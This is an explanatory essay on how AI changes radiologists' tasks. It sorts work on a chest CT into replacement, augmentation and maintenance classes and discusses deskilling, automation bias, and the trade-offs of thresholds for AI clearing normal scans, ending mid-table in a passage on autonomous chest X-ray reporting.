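# Replacement, augmentation and maintenance tasks in AI-assisted radiology, and their effect on deskilling

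## Radiology work as a set of tasks

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease and guide treatment. Radiologists are the physicians who read these images, which come from X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT). A CT scanner uses a rotating X-ray source to produce a stack of cross-sections. Over the past decade, hospitals have added artificial intelligence (AI) to this work, usually neural networks trained on large collections of scans. Most of these models detect a single finding in one type of image, according to the Works in Progress magazine essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. For example, a model might only detect lung nodules, small round spots that are occasionally early cancers, in chest CTs.

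Radiology departments adopt AI one task at a time. The software completes some tasks alone, helps radiologists with others, and creates new ones, because somebody has to check that it still works. Each change alters what radiologists practise. A radiologist who no longer measures nodules may get worse at it, and may then fail to notice when the software measures one wrongly. Whether this happens, and what a department can do about it, depends a good deal on which task the software takes over.

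### One chest CT from referral to report

A former smoker has had a cough for two months, and her family doctor requests a chest CT. The first task is justification, which means judging whether the scan will probably do more good than its radiation does harm, and whether a simpler test would answer the question. Some hospitals have software that advises doctors as they order scans. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025), a Stanford University preprint, found mixed evidence on whether such advice reduces the volume of imaging.

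The next task is protocolling, in which a radiologist reads the patient's history and decides how to run the scan, including how much of the body to cover, how thin to make the slices, and whether to inject a contrast dye. Langlotz cites recent work in which software could have protocolled 69% of imaging studies automatically, with 95% accuracy. A technologist then positions the patient and acquires the scan, and a reconstruction program, sometimes using AI, turns the raw signals into images.

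A finished scan joins a queue called the worklist. Triage software can move scans that probably show something serious up the queue. This helps the patients whose scans are moved up, but the radiologist still has to read every scan, so Langlotz expects triage to save almost no time.

Reading a scan involves several tasks, though an experienced radiologist may run them together in seconds. Detection is noticing a spot in the right lung. Measurement is finding its diameter or volume and comparing that with any earlier scan. Interpretation is deciding what the spot means in a particular patient, such as whether it is an old scar, an infection or a cancer in a former smoker with a cough. Products already cover the first two tasks and part of the third. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company statement, describes software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared to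 help physicians detect nodules of 4 to 30 mm, measure them, and characterise their texture, edges and calcium content. A companion product measures calcium in the heart's arteries on the same scan, though nobody requested that measurement. Radiologists have to validate and report such additional findings, which can lengthen their day.

The radiologist then writes and signs a report that describes the findings and gives a conclusion. Language models can now produce a first draft. If the finding is urgent or unexpected, someone has to phone the referring doctor. If the spot looks like cancer, the scan goes to a multidisciplinary meeting, where surgeons, oncologists and radiologists agree on a diagnosis and a treatment plan. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* identifies preparation as the most time-consuming part of these meetings, because the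 radiologist must review all the patient's imaging.

### Jobs and tasks

Labour economists define a task as a unit of work activity that produces some output, such as a measured nodule or a signed report. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person holds. Langlotz notes that economists prefer to study automation by task, and the chest CT makes the reason fairly clear. Products on the market do parts of a radiologist's job, some well and some badly, but none does the whole job. Their effect on the job depends on how large those parts are and on what fills the time the products free.

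Langlotz took the share of working time that radiologists spend on each task, estimated how much each type of AI would shorten or lengthen that task within five years, and multiplied the effects together, assuming they are independent. Protocolling takes 5.5% of a radiologist's time, so software that removes 60% of it, his central guess, would save only about 3% of the working week. AI report drafting would save about 13%, because its 20% cut applies to the two-thirds of working time that Langlotz assigns to performing and interpreting studies. In total, he estimated that AI would reduce hours by 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%.

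That range is wide because Langlotz had no reliable measurements for many of the effects and filled the gaps with his own judgement. He also left out the time that monitoring the AI would take. The total covers only hours, and two tools that save equal time can affect skill very differently if one removes clerical work and the other removes the reading of normal X-rays.

### How radiologists spend the day

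The time shares in such models are based on a handful of small observational studies. In the best known, *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi et al., 2013), a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists through their working days at three Vancouver-area hospitals in autumn 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 43.8% on other professional work, including supervising scans, performing image-guided procedures and consulting with physicians. They averaged six interactions an hour with other health staff, and more than four in five of these directly affected a patient's care at that moment.

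The published accounts differ on whether the 43.8% includes protocolling. Dhanoa and colleagues' abstract includes it, whereas Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, lists it separately at 12.7% and gives 7.1% for personal time. Yee's four figures add up to 100%, so her breakdown is probably right.

The figure of "a third of their time" probably does not generalise very far. The observer logged about 154 hours, all on weekday-style shifts starting at 8 a.m., and one of the three hospitals was an academic centre where radiologists also teach. Langlotz averaged this study with a second one, of a single neuroradiology fellow, and arrived at 66.7% for interpretation, but his category also includes performing procedures. He suspected that even this was too low for ordinary practices and reran his model with 80%, which changed the reduction in hours only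 from 33% to 35%. For on-call work, *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites a figure of about 37% for tasks *other* than interpretation, and an average of 72 phone calls in a twelve-hour night shift. On these figures, reading takes somewhere between a third and four-fifths of a radiologist's time, depending on the post, and is interrupted throughout.

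### Hinton's prediction and the workforce since

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to a 2026 article in Knowable Magazine.

The five years passed and the shortage of radiologists got worse. Works in Progress reports that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, with vacancy rates at an all-time high and average pay of $520,000, more than 48% above the 2015 level. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a 30% shortfall of radiologists against demand in the United Kingdom. Works in Progress and Langlotz disagree about whether the American workforce has grown, but neither describes a decline. Works in Progress reports rising headcounts, while Langlotz calls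 the number of radiologists "relatively static".

Demand explains much of this. Langlotz reports that the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, has nearly doubled in a decade. The ACR Bulletin, published by the American College of Radiology, reports a slower rise among Medicare patients, with imaging per patient up 13% between 2005 and 2021. Works in Progress adds that models lose accuracy outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, that malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses no physician has reviewed, and that radiologists have always done more than read scans.

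Hinton was wrong about the date, and wrong to infer that radiologists would not be needed once software could read images. His failed prediction is weaker evidence about the next ten years. Beger and colleagues (two radiologists and an employee of the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare) each forecast what the job will look like in 2035, and two of the three expect fewer radiologists.

### How many AI devices exist, and how many radiologists use them

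The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. The 4 September 2026 update has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,230 of these, or 76%, as radiology devices. Cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. Annual authorisations across all specialties rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

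The true number is probably higher. The FDA compiles its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also omits authorised devices until the FDA publishes their decision summaries.

The requirements for authorisation are modest. All but 61 of the 1,614 devices came through a route called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers who studied 1,357 cleared devices found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

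A count of products does not measure how many people use them, and there is much less data on use. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying it in radiology reported a high degree of success. Both figures are old for this field. Knowable Magazine reports more recent data on training from a 2026 American Medical Association survey, in which more than a quarter of responding physicians across all specialties had received no training about AI and 11% had received a lot.

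### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three numbers describe how a reader, human or machine, will perform on a given set of patients. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with the disease whom the reader correctly identifies. Specificity is the percentage of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. Prevalence is the percentage of the group who have the disease. It varies between groups of patients, so the same software can perform very differently in a cancer clinic and a screening programme.

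The table takes an invented tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and applies it to two groups of 10,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Correct all-clears | 8,100 | 8,910 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8% |
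| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.1% |

With the same tool, half of the alarms are real at 10% prevalence, but only about one in twelve is at 1%. The last row matters more for anyone who supervises the software. A radiologist who double-checks its all-clears in the low-prevalence group will look at roughly 890 scans for each case it missed, and will agree with it on all the others.

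Having a radiologist check an AI tool's results is useful only if the radiologist catches cases the tool misses. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. He would still keep the radiologists because they would find some of the nodules the tool missed, but this assumes that they can still find nodules themselves.

### Ways of losing a skill

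Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or pattern from faulty AI output. Beger and colleagues take all three terms from earlier research on clinical trainees. Mis-skilling could begin with a model like one a radiologist described to Works in Progress, which labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. A beginner who trusted those labels would learn to mistake staples for bleeding.

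Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It differs from deskilling because it can affect a radiologist whose skills are intact. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) lists over-trust in machines and the deskilling of practitioners as separate risks. One way to tell them apart is to switch the software off. A radiologist who has only automation bias will find the tumour, but a deskilled one may not. The two probably reinforce each other, since radiologists who doubt their own judgement have more reason to defer to the software.

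A lost skill is also harder to restore in a generation of trainees than in one radiologist. A radiologist who has grown rusty at reading chest X-rays can practise again and ask colleagues for help in the meantime. Trainees who never learned may not know what they lack, and would need teaching from the beginning by older radiologists who can still do the task. Beger and colleagues regard it as an open question whether AI will have this effect across a whole specialty's training. The profession could lose a skill without any radiologist getting worse, if those who have it retire and their replacements never learned it. Nobody would then be left to teach the skill, or to establish independently what a scan shows when someone wants to test the software.

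## How tasks are sorted into three classes

After a hospital installs AI, its radiologists stop practising some tasks. A department can identify these by sorting its tasks according to what people do with the software's output. In a replacement task, the AI completes the work without a human checking each case. In an augmentation task, a human does the work or signs it off with help from the AI's output. A maintenance task is new human work that exists because the AI is in use, such as testing the software on the hospital's own scans.

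### Three questions for each task

The sorting starts from a list of tasks, like the one for the former smoker's chest CT. The department then asks three questions about each:

1. Does the AI's output take effect without anyone checking it for that patient? If so, this is a replacement task.
2. If not, does a human make or approve the decision with the AI's output in view? If so, this is an augmentation task.
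3. What new work does the AI create? That work joins the list as one or more maintenance tasks.

A task that involves no AI belongs to none of the three classes. A task's class depends on the hospital as well as the product. For example, a nodule detector supports an augmentation task at hospitals where radiologists search every scan themselves, but performs a replacement task at hospitals where they open only the scans it flags.

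Checking AI output is human work that AI creates, so it could count as augmentation or maintenance. *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists* distinguishes two loops that help classify most cases. In the patient care loop, a radiologist supervises the AI's result for one person. In the AI management loop, the hospital sets an acceptable level of performance, has radiologists label a set of its own scans with the right answers, and tests the software against those labels. It repeats the test when its patients, equipment or imaging protocols change. Rejecting a false nodule mark on one scan is therefore part of an augmentation task, while counting last month's false marks is maintenance.

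The three classes have no known single source and combine ideas from several lines of research on tasks. One is the economists' distinction between automation, in which technology substitutes for labour, and augmentation, in which technology complements it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) applied that distinction to conversations with the chatbot Claude and labelled 57% of them augmentative. Its labels depend on how the user and the chatbot worked together, which is not quite the same as whether anybody checked the result. Crowston and Bolici, in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, used press articles to distinguish decision support, blended decision making and complete automation. The closest match is *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic theory paper in which a human verifies the output of an augmented step but not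 of an automated one.

Other papers sort tasks by their nature. *Diagnosing the Impact of AI on Radiology in China* (2021) split the job into four tasks and asked how much creativity and compassion each one needs. On that basis, AI would take over evaluating the patient's history and interpreting the results, which make up about half of a radiologist's work, and humans would keep performing the imaging and communicating the results. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so it cannot show which tasks radiologists in a particular hospital still practise, because hospitals use the same software differently.

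The three questions identify a task's current class, but not the class it should be in. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) suggest three properties for deciding that in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators. Verifiability is whether a qualified person can inspect the output and spot a failure. Reversibility is whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm. Stakes are the consequences of a wrong or late decision. Worklist ordering does fairly well on all three, since a radiologist will read every scan anyway. A finding of "no nodule" does badly, because verifying it requires searching the scan again, and a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it has grown.

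### The chest CT, sorted

The table sorts the chest CT for an invented but plausible department.

| Task | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the scan | Augmentation | Software advises the family doctor, who decides |
| Protocolling | Augmentation | Software proposes a protocol and a radiologist approves it |
| Positioning the patient and acquiring the scan | None | A technologist does this without AI |
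| Reconstructing the images | Replacement | Nobody compares the images with the raw signals |
| Ordering the worklist | Replacement | Software moves scans up the queue without approval |
| Detecting nodules | Augmentation | The radiologist searches the whole scan and accepts or rejects each mark |
| Measuring nodules | Replacement | The diameter goes into the draft report and nobody measures again |
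| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries | Augmentation | The radiologist validates the result before reporting it |
| Interpreting the nodule | Augmentation | Software describes its texture and edges, and the radiologist decides what it is |
| Writing the report | Augmentation | A language model drafts it, and the radiologist edits and signs |
| Phoning the referring doctor | None | The radiologist calls |
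| Presenting at the multidisciplinary meeting | None | The radiologist reviews the images and presents them |
| Testing the nodule software on local scans | Maintenance | The hospital needs to know that it works on its own patients |
| Labelling scans for those tests | Maintenance | The test needs right answers that do not come from the software |
| Retesting after a scanner upgrade | Maintenance | New equipment can change the software's accuracy |

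Measurement is the task whose class is most open to dispute. Many departments would call it augmentation, since a radiologist signs the report that contains the diameter. But the signature covers the whole report, and nobody in this department repeats the measurement. Wu and colleagues list "ceremonial" human approval among the ways human control fails. To find the true class, a department would have to watch its radiologists at work or count how often they change the number, though six months without a change could mean either that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking it.

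The same doubt applies to the three forecasts for 2035 in Beger and colleagues. Korchi expects AI to act as a co-pilot on routine scans, and Beger expects it to draft reports that radiologists validate, so both keep routine reading as an augmentation task. Agten expects AI to read routine scans autonomously while a large remote workforce audits its output at high volume, for little more than a trainee's pay. Routine reading will still be an augmentation task if those auditors look properly at each scan before signing, but it will be a replacement task if they sign too quickly to do so.

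### How a task changes class

A new rule can move a task from one class to another while the software stays the same. The automatic protocolling that Langlotz cites would handle about 690 of 1,000 requests and get about 35 of those wrong. If a radiologist approves every protocol, she may catch the 35 errors. If the department lets technologists run the 690 without her approval, protocolling becomes a replacement task for those patients, and the errors reach the scanner unless a technologist notices them. The radiologist still protocols the other 310, which are probably the unusual ones.

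The same task can belong to different classes for different groups of patients. Suppose the nodule software gives every scan a score from 0 to 100, and the department lets it clear scans that score below 5, so that no radiologist searches them for nodules. If 300 scans in every 1,000 score below 5, detection is a replacement task for those 300 and an augmentation task for the other 700. Raising the threshold to 10 might move another 150 scans from augmentation to replacement. A department that records detection only as "augmentation", without the threshold, will miss both the split and the shift.

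The law can also keep a task in one class however accurate the software becomes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, and the European Society of Radiology argues in *Guiding AI in radiology* that whoever oversees an AI system should generally be trained in the task it performs. Some online commenters on the forecasts by Beger and colleagues took the Act to require a radiologist's sign-off. If they are right, the law would have to change before AI could read scans alone at scale. But "oversight" could also mean monitoring a system without approving each result, which would leave more room for replacement tasks. According to Works in Progress, US regulators have been as reluctant as insurers to accept fully autonomous models.

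### Langlotz's model of working hours

Most of the AI tools in Langlotz's model of radiologists' hours fit into the three classes, although he does not use the classes himself. He divided reading time among types of scan, using the number of each performed per year in the United States, the share that radiologists interpret, and a standard measure of the work each one involves. He then listed AI applications drawn from Medicare's coding manual, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations (O*NET) and the medical literature.

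The table gives his main estimates, with the class that each tool would fall into.

| Tool | Class | Time affected | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing normal mammograms | Replacement | Reading mammograms | −50% | −30% to −60% |
| Clearing normal X-rays | Replacement | Reading X-rays | −40% | −30% to −50% |
| Clearing other normal scans | Replacement | Reading other scans | −3% | −1% to −5% |
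| Drafting reports | Augmentation | Reading, all types | −20% | −10% to −30% |
| Selecting protocols | Either | Protocolling | −60% | −30% to −70% |
| Detecting abnormalities on X-rays | Augmentation | Reading X-rays | −5% | 0% to −15% |
| Detecting abnormalities on other scans | Augmentation | Reading other scans | 0% | −5% to +5% |
| Summarising the patient's record | Augmentation | Reading, all types | −2% | 0% to −4% |
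| Ordering the worklist | Replacement | Reading, all types | −1% | 0% to −5% |
| Reporting findings nobody requested | Augmentation | Reading CT and X-rays | +2% | 0% to +5% |
| Testing and monitoring the AI | Maintenance | Not in the model | – | – |

For mammograms, multiplying the factors for record summaries, clearing, worklist order, suggested diagnoses and report drafting gives 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.38, so reading time would fall by about 62%. The same calculation gives a fall of about 55% for X-rays and 26% for CT. AI clears hardly any CT scans, so most of the time saved there comes from report drafting.

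The figures for clearing normal scans are probably too high. The underlying studies found that AI could identify up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal. Langlotz treats these maximums as the share of reading time saved, and applies the 40% to all X-rays. But normal images are usually quicker to read. If 40 normal X-rays take a minute each and 60 others take two minutes each, clearing the normal ones removes 40% of the images but only 25% of the reading time.

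The assumption that the effects are independent is doubtful, because a tool that clears the easy scans leaves the radiologist with harder ones, and a language model may draft reports on those less well. Langlotz puts his projected 33% cut in hours near the upper end of the likely range, because hospitals will adopt the tools in phases and may resist letting AI clear scans on its own.

### Role separation and levels of autonomy

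Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, divide the work by who acts when. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

- **AI-first:** software does the opening part of the work, such as gathering the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
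- **Doctor-first:** the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and software follows with complementary tasks such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** AI manages some cases entirely, radiologists manage others, and the two share the rest.

AI-first and doctor-first work both consist mainly of augmentation tasks, and the three questions would hardly distinguish them. The order may still matter for skill, because a radiologist who goes first can form an opinion before AI output influences it. Case allocation produces replacement tasks for the patients whose scans no radiologist opens, much as the threshold of 5 did for nodules. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for overnight chest X-rays and switches to doctor-first when teaching residents. That centre would need one table to sort its overnight tasks and another for teaching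 hours.

An experiment with radiologists by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal and his co-authors gives some support to case allocation. They found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and overlooked how much the two relied on the same information. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the researchers concluded, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Their analysis covers accuracy and cost at one moment, and does not consider what happens to radiologists' skill once they no longer see the cases that go to the AI.

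Another approach ranks AI by how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0 the radiologist does everything by hand. At Level 1, which according to the paper described most of the world's radiology in 2021, machines help with storing and adjusting images. At Level 2 software prioritises scans and assists with diagnosis, but a radiologist must approve every diagnosis. At Level 3 the AI decides alone under predefined conditions, and a radiologist is available when those conditions aren't met. At Level 4 a radiologist steps in only when the AI asks, and at Level 5 the AI handles the case from first diagnosis to report.

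The boundary between augmentation and replacement falls between Levels 2 and 3. However, a level describes a whole system, and the department in the table would be at several levels at once because image reconstruction runs unsupervised while a radiologist still supervises detection. The top of the scale is also unclear, because Ghuwalewala and colleagues define Level 5 as full automation but then predict that AI will work as an assistant "under radiologist supervision".

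The larger difference concerns maintenance. Ghuwalewala and colleagues imagine Level 5 systems that adapt continually and resist drift, the change in accuracy that follows changes in patients, scanners or software. The need for maintenance would then shrink as autonomy grew, whereas in the three-way sorting it would normally grow, because once nobody checks individual results, errors are found mainly through testing and monitoring. The paper has no evidence that such systems exist, and all four authors list an affiliation with DeepTek, which sells AI for radiology.

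*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* places clinical tasks along a continuum from human-centred practice to full automation, rather than in separate classes. A continuum better describes tasks like measurement, where a radiologist may glance at the line the AI drew without redrawing it. For a study of skill, though, asking whether anyone still does or checks the task is more useful than placing it on a scale, because a department can observe the answer.

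### The objection that tasks depend on one another

All these schemes assume that a department can hand a task to software without changing the rest of the work. Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, reject this as a "reductionist view of work", a criticism they take from the organisational researchers Stephen Barley and Matthew Beane. Tasks form chains in which the output of one is the input to the next. A radiologist can measure only the nodules that someone has detected, and her interpretation depends on both the detection and the measurement.

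Willems and colleagues give the example of people who work with data. Some preferred to keep cleaning their datasets by hand, although this was among the easiest of their tasks to automate. The cleaning gave them a rest from harder work and showed them what was in the data. Reading a run of normal X-rays might do the same for a radiologist, in which case handing those X-rays to AI would also change how well she reads the difficult ones. Willems and colleagues did not study radiologists, and they caution that their observation needs larger samples.

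Aristidou (2026) argues in *Reconfiguring work* that AI changes the connections between tasks in radiology, and that these changes matter more than whether any single task goes to a machine. Her example is outlining organs at risk. Handing that narrow task to AI can alter who is accountable, how staff coordinate, and which profession does what. The evidence is thin, since she cites two 2022 conference papers she co-authored and gives no measurements from them.

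Aristidou identifies a real gap in the sorting. As AI takes on measurement or protocolling, the remaining human part may pass from radiologists to radiographers, technologists or other clinicians. The second question is only whether a human still decides, so protocolling would stay an augmentation task in the table even if technologists approved the protocols and every radiologist in the department stopped practising it. The table therefore needs another column for who does the checking if it is to be used to study deskilling.

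Demirer and colleagues give an economic reason why tasks move to AI in groups. In their model, a firm can join several AI steps into a chain and have a human verify only the last output, which takes the same effort however long the chain is. Each added AI step makes the whole chain less likely to succeed, but giving that step to a human splits the chain and adds another output to verify. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a human would do better in isolation.

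This could happen to measurement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a radiologist needs 30 seconds to measure a nodule and 40 seconds to verify the AI's measurement. Suppose the AI can also detect the nodule and draft the report. If the radiologist does the measuring, she spends 40 seconds confirming the detection, 30 seconds measuring and 60 seconds checking the draft, or 130 seconds in total. If the AI does all three steps, she spends only the 60 seconds checking the draft. Even if the longer chain of AI steps makes an extra 10% of drafts fail, and each failure takes five minutes to redo, the average rises only to 90 seconds. The department therefore saves time by automating the measurement, even though the radiologist can measure a nodule faster than she can verify the AI's measurement.

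That calculation assumes that the radiologist notices a bad draft. A draft with a wrong diameter reads as smoothly as one with the right diameter, so the saving depends on her ability to catch an error made two steps earlier. Measurement would also become a replacement task without anyone deciding it should, because the department would regard the whole chain as supervised.

The evidence that work moves this way comes from outside radiology. Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with the order of steps in business processes and in O*NET occupations. The steps AI performed were consecutive far more often than expected by chance, and AI was more likely to perform a step in workflows where it also performed the neighbouring ones. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to supply it, but they found a similar pattern in business processes that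 practitioners had put in order. No hospital has reported a comparable test for a chest CT.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts the task model. In a June 2025 comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, he observes that the radiology workforce is growing even though, as far as he can tell, there is no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI. He suspects that the model appeals to people mainly when they think about other people's jobs, and that few would accept that automating a list of defined tasks would automate their own.

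His premise about performance was contestable, since models often lose accuracy in new hospitals, and rising demand explains much of the growth in jobs. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that radiology is a telling case of automation. But Narayanan is probably right that no list of tasks captures a whole job. This is a reason against using such a list to predict employment, but a weaker objection to using one to find out which of the listed tasks a radiologist still practises.

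### Redoing the sorting for the whole workflow

A defender of the sorting can accept that tasks interact and redo the table whenever one of them moves. Willems and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They keep tasks as the unit of analysis but map the handoffs between them by observing who passes what to whom in the workplace. Wu and colleagues propose a written record for each workflow, covering what the AI may do, where humans review or override it, what happens in unfamiliar cases and outages, and how much effort goes into checking and repair.

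If the department moved measurement from augmentation to replacement, it would ask the three questions again for every task that uses the diameter, because looking at measurement alone would not show what else has to change. The radiologist's review of the draft would become the only chance to catch a wrong diameter before it reaches the referring doctor, so the department might have her remeasure any nodule close to a treatment threshold. The multidisciplinary meeting compares this year's diameter with last year's, so someone would have to check that both came from the same version of the software. The department would also add a maintenance task, a monthly audit in which a radiologist remeasures a sample of nodules.

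If each of the twelve patient-care tasks in the table could go to a human, to a human with AI, or to AI alone, there would be 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, combinations, too many to go through one by one. Demirer and colleagues prove that a firm can find the cheapest arrangement in their model without checking them all. However, their method needs a cost for everything that matters, and nobody has a price for a radiologist's declining ability to measure. In practice, when one task changes class, a department would re-sort only the tasks next to it and might miss effects further away.

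When one task passes a result to another, such as a nodule's diameter, the link between them can mostly be traced. The link is much harder to trace when practice at one task builds skill used in another, because nothing recorded passes between them. For example, measuring a nodule by hand makes a radiologist look closely at its edges, which may be part of how she learned to tell a scar from a cancer. If software takes over the measuring, the classification doesn't show this lost practice, because interpretation keeps the same inputs, stays in the same class and is signed by the same person.

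Wu and colleagues accept that a workflow can meet every condition at the start and fail later because the people who oversee it lose the competence to do so. They also point out that junior staff develop judgement through the tasks most suitable for AI, which are frequent, well defined and easy to verify. They propose observing workers' skills repeatedly over time, but their worked example is a social survey and they report no trial in a hospital. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a proposal for dividing tasks in medical training, uses the clinician's own ability to define its categories. It describes deskilling as a task moving from a zone in which the clinician can regulate her own work to one in which she needs support. A department can place a task in such a zone only by testing the person who does it, and few departments would learn from a workflow record that a radiologist had become worse at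 telling scars from cancers.

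## Tasks that AI takes over

Reading normal scans is probably the largest task that radiology departments could hand to AI entirely. Most screening mammograms and many chest X-rays show no disease. In Langlotz's model of working hours, software that identified normal scans and reported them without a radiologist opening them saved more of the time spent on these examinations than any other tool.

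### Scores and thresholds

The manufacturer or the hospital sets a threshold for the abnormality score. The software clears every scan that scores below the threshold and sends the rest to a radiologist. One nodule detector, for example, cleared scans that scored below 5.

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a product designed to find disease could be used to exclude normal chest X-rays. Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 looks for ten abnormalities, such as nodules and fluid around the lungs, and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers used the highest of the ten scores as the score for the whole image. If an X-ray scored 8 for fluid and less for everything else, its overall score would be 8, and a threshold of 10 would classify it as normal. An abnormality outside the ten cannot raise the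 score, which may be why the software classified an X-ray as normal when it showed a mass at the root of the lung, later confirmed by CT.

In a hypothetical screening programme, 60 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer. The AI clears the 6,000 mammograms that score below its threshold, including 2 that show cancer, and radiologists read the other 4,000. The table compares this threshold with a stricter one, a looser one and no AI.

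| | No AI | 3,000 cleared | 6,000 cleared | 8,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that no human sees | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Mammograms radiologists read | 10,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Cancers among those | 60 | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| Prevalence among those | 0.6% | 0.86% | 1.45% | 2.6% |
| Normal mammograms per cancer | 166 | 116 | 68 | 37 |

At the middle threshold, radiologists do 60% fewer readings, and 2 women with cancer get a normal report that no human has checked. Their cancers will be found when they notice a lump or return for the next screening. Radiologists might have missed these cancers too, since a tumour with such a low score is probably faint, so using the AI could add anywhere from 0 to 2 missed cancers. Clearing mammograms by AI also prevents some false alarms. If radiologists wrongly recall 1.5% of healthy women, reading the 5,998 healthy mammograms in the cleared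 group would have caused up to 90 unnecessary recalls, though probably far fewer, because these are the least suspicious images.

Moving the threshold from 6,000 to 8,000 clears a third more mammograms and quadruples the number of unseen cancers. Real thresholds show a similar pattern. Schalekamp and colleagues ran the Lunit software on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, which three chest radiologists had labelled. At a cautious threshold, it cleared 314 X-rays, 4 of which had an urgent finding. At the manufacturer's default, it cleared 753, 28 of which had one. One in 79 of the X-rays cleared at the cautious threshold had an urgent finding, compared with one in 18 of the 439 extra X-rays cleared at the default.

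The trade-off worsened even more sharply when Louis Plesner, a Danish radiologist, and his co-authors tested another product on X-rays from 1,961 patients, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). Of these X-rays, 730 were unremarkable and 1,231 had something worth reporting. According to ConsultantLive, the strictest of three thresholds cleared about 179 of the unremarkable X-rays and missed one abnormal X-ray. The next threshold cleared about 165 more but missed 11 more abnormal ones. The loosest cleared only about 41 more and missed another 12, so a department would have little reason to loosen the threshold that far.

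The choice of threshold should take into account how serious the AI's misses are, as well as how many there are. When Plesner's group set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports, its misses were on average more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's symptoms and history when they interpret an image, and the AI does not. He concludes that AI has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can issue normal reports without lowering the standard of care.

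### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is the best-known product built for this purpose. It writes and signs reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to the radiologists' worklist.

Three evaluations of ChestLink compared its results with human readings. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. The study is not fully independent, because one of the researchers works for Oxipit and the company's software also sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) was an external evaluation at four hospitals around Copenhagen, in which three thoracic radiologists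 labelled the images. The largest evaluation used reports from Birmingham, England, but the only account of it is a conference summary, AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

| | X-rays analysed | Cleared by the AI | Cleared despite an abnormality | Cleared despite a serious abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
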